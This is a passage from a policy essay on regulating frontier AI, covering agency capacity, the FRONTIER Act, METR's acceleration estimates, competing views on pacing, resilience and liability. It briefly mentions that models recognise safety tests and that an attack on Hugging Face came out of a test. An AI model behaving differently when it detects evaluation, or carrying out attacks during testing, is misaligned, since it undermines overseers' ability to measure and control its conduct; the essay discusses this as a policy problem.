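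Political attention also fades quickly. Mengesha notes that many researchers expect governments to accept costly measures only after a harmful incident or a near miss. The attack on Hugging Face was such an incident, but almost five months later Congress has passed no law in response. The companies' appeals may also be losing their effect. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) found that lawmakers increasingly treat AI leaders as a political liability. The industry also argues both for and against regulation, which probably weakens its appeals further. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, told Axios that "there is no path forward without regulation", while people with stakes in OpenAI paid for much of the campaign against state rules.

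### Small offices and slow procedure

*National Governance* describes three gaps in existing institutions: too little technical expertise, poor coordination between agencies, and procedures that move more slowly than AI. All three were visible in 2026. The European Commission's AI safety unit had only about 40 people. In the United States, the National Security Agency leads one testing programme, CAISI runs another, a different part of the Commerce Department controls exports, and the FRONTIER Act would add a new under secretary. If a model failed a test during a waiting period, officials might need time just to settle who should act.

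In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. The comparison is a little unfair to legislators, but release dates support it. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, it could release two more models in the 180 days that the FRONTIER Act allows for writing minimum standards. Parekh's *Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (2026) describes governments as mostly debating, drafting and waiting.

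Acting quickly also has dangers, as the June export directive showed. A better remedy is to give an agency limited emergency powers in advance, as the FRONTIER Act would, so that legislators can debate the procedure before a crisis.

### Tests and thresholds

The technical obstacles include tests that models recognise and outsiders can't repeat. Even a good measurement may not show whether a developer has crossed a threshold. METR's estimates of the acceleration at Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, so a law that applied above 1.5 times would cover the company under some of METR's analyses but not others.

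The choice of task can matter as much as the analysis. METR's figure concerns well-specified tasks, whose answers a program can check. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on such tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first trial of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers by frontier agents. The researchers plan to repeat the trial regularly, which is necessary because results may be out of date within a few months. Regulators would think AI-driven research was well under way if they relied on METR's measure, but that it had hardly begun if they relied on this trial.

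Lifland sees no way to avoid contested judgements about which models to block, and would rather limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research and development. Inspectors can measure computing power more easily than danger. But the limit would slow harmless research as much as dangerous research.

These obstacles also make one another worse. While the tests are weak, opponents of regulation can say that nobody has demonstrated the danger. Legislators who doubt the danger will not pay for a larger agency, and a small one can do little to improve the tests.

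### Three views of the right mix

Supporters of binding pacing want laws that slow the most capable developers and an international agreement that keeps rivals from exploiting the delay. They disagree about how far to go. Amodei wants a waiting period and thresholds, while Lifland wants to pause research and development during negotiations with China. Häggström compares Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. Their positions all depend on the worst danger coming from rapid gains in capability, researchers using the extra time well, and governments being able to build the necessary checks before they need them.

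The effect of a pause also depends on which part of AI development it delays, and the most publicized pauses may be the least effective. Lifland estimates from modelling that Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. The group suspects that this estimate is slightly low. By contrast, using the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

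The political scientist Dave Karpf accepts the need for limits but does not accept that AI companies should design them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was leading the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it down. That is a good argument for having officials choose how long to wait, but it has no bearing on whether waiting is a good idea.

Kapoor and colleagues think the argument over slowing down AI neglects what happens outside the laboratories. They chart how seriously people take AI's power to transform society against how seriously they take the bottlenecks that delay its effects, such as regulation, professional habits and organisational inertia. They argue that many AI executives and some of the industry's harshest critics take AI's power seriously but ignore the bottlenecks, while defenders of the status quo do the opposite. The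 "missing quadrant" takes both seriously. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years, so reformers should ask how to make the trials faster without making them unsafe.

The position builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor likened AI to electricity and the internet. Kapoor and colleagues now expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, and they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They therefore want many kinds of defence, and think the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

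Suppose criminals use AI to attack hospitals 1,000 times a year, and safeguards on the models stop 99% of the attempts, so ten succeed. Raising the safeguards to 99.5% would halve the number of attacks that disrupt a hospital. Backup systems that let half of the affected hospitals carry on as normal would do the same, and they would also work against an attacker who used an open model with no safeguards.

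This strategy depends on AI's effects arriving slowly enough for institutions to adapt, and on society being able to recover from the failures. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) share the concern for resilience, but their finding in *Load-Bearing* that American critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks is a reason to doubt the first assumption. Slow adoption also did not delay the attack on Hugging Face, because the attack came out of a test, though better defences at Hugging Face might have stopped it. Resilience is worth funding under any of the three strategies, but it can't be the main protection against a disaster from which nobody recovers.

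Advocates of light regulation would rely on existing law, voluntary commitments and competition, and make new rules only for harms that existing law can't handle. Sacks's objection to fixed costs supports this approach, because licensing costs every applicant money, while lawsuits cost only the companies that are sued. California's lawsuit against OpenAI is the best evidence for it, since the attorney general could challenge the handling of autonomous agents under statutes that don't mention AI. The approach also avoids having to predict which capabilities will be dangerous.

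Existing law depends on courts acting in time, victims being able to trace the harm to a company, and the company being able to pay. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of a disaster that would do $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion. A precaution that cost $20 billion and halved the risk would save society $50 billion but the company only $5 billion, so a company that considered only its own interest would not take it. Existing law therefore works better for moderate harms with an identifiable culprit than for the catastrophes that the frontier laws address.

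Amodei wants both liability and regulation, and would not let a company escape a lawsuit merely by showing it had complied with an AI law. A consistent supporter of light regulation should at least agree that the older state laws must stay in force, because there would be much less existing law to rely on if a federal statute displaced the ones California is using against OpenAI.
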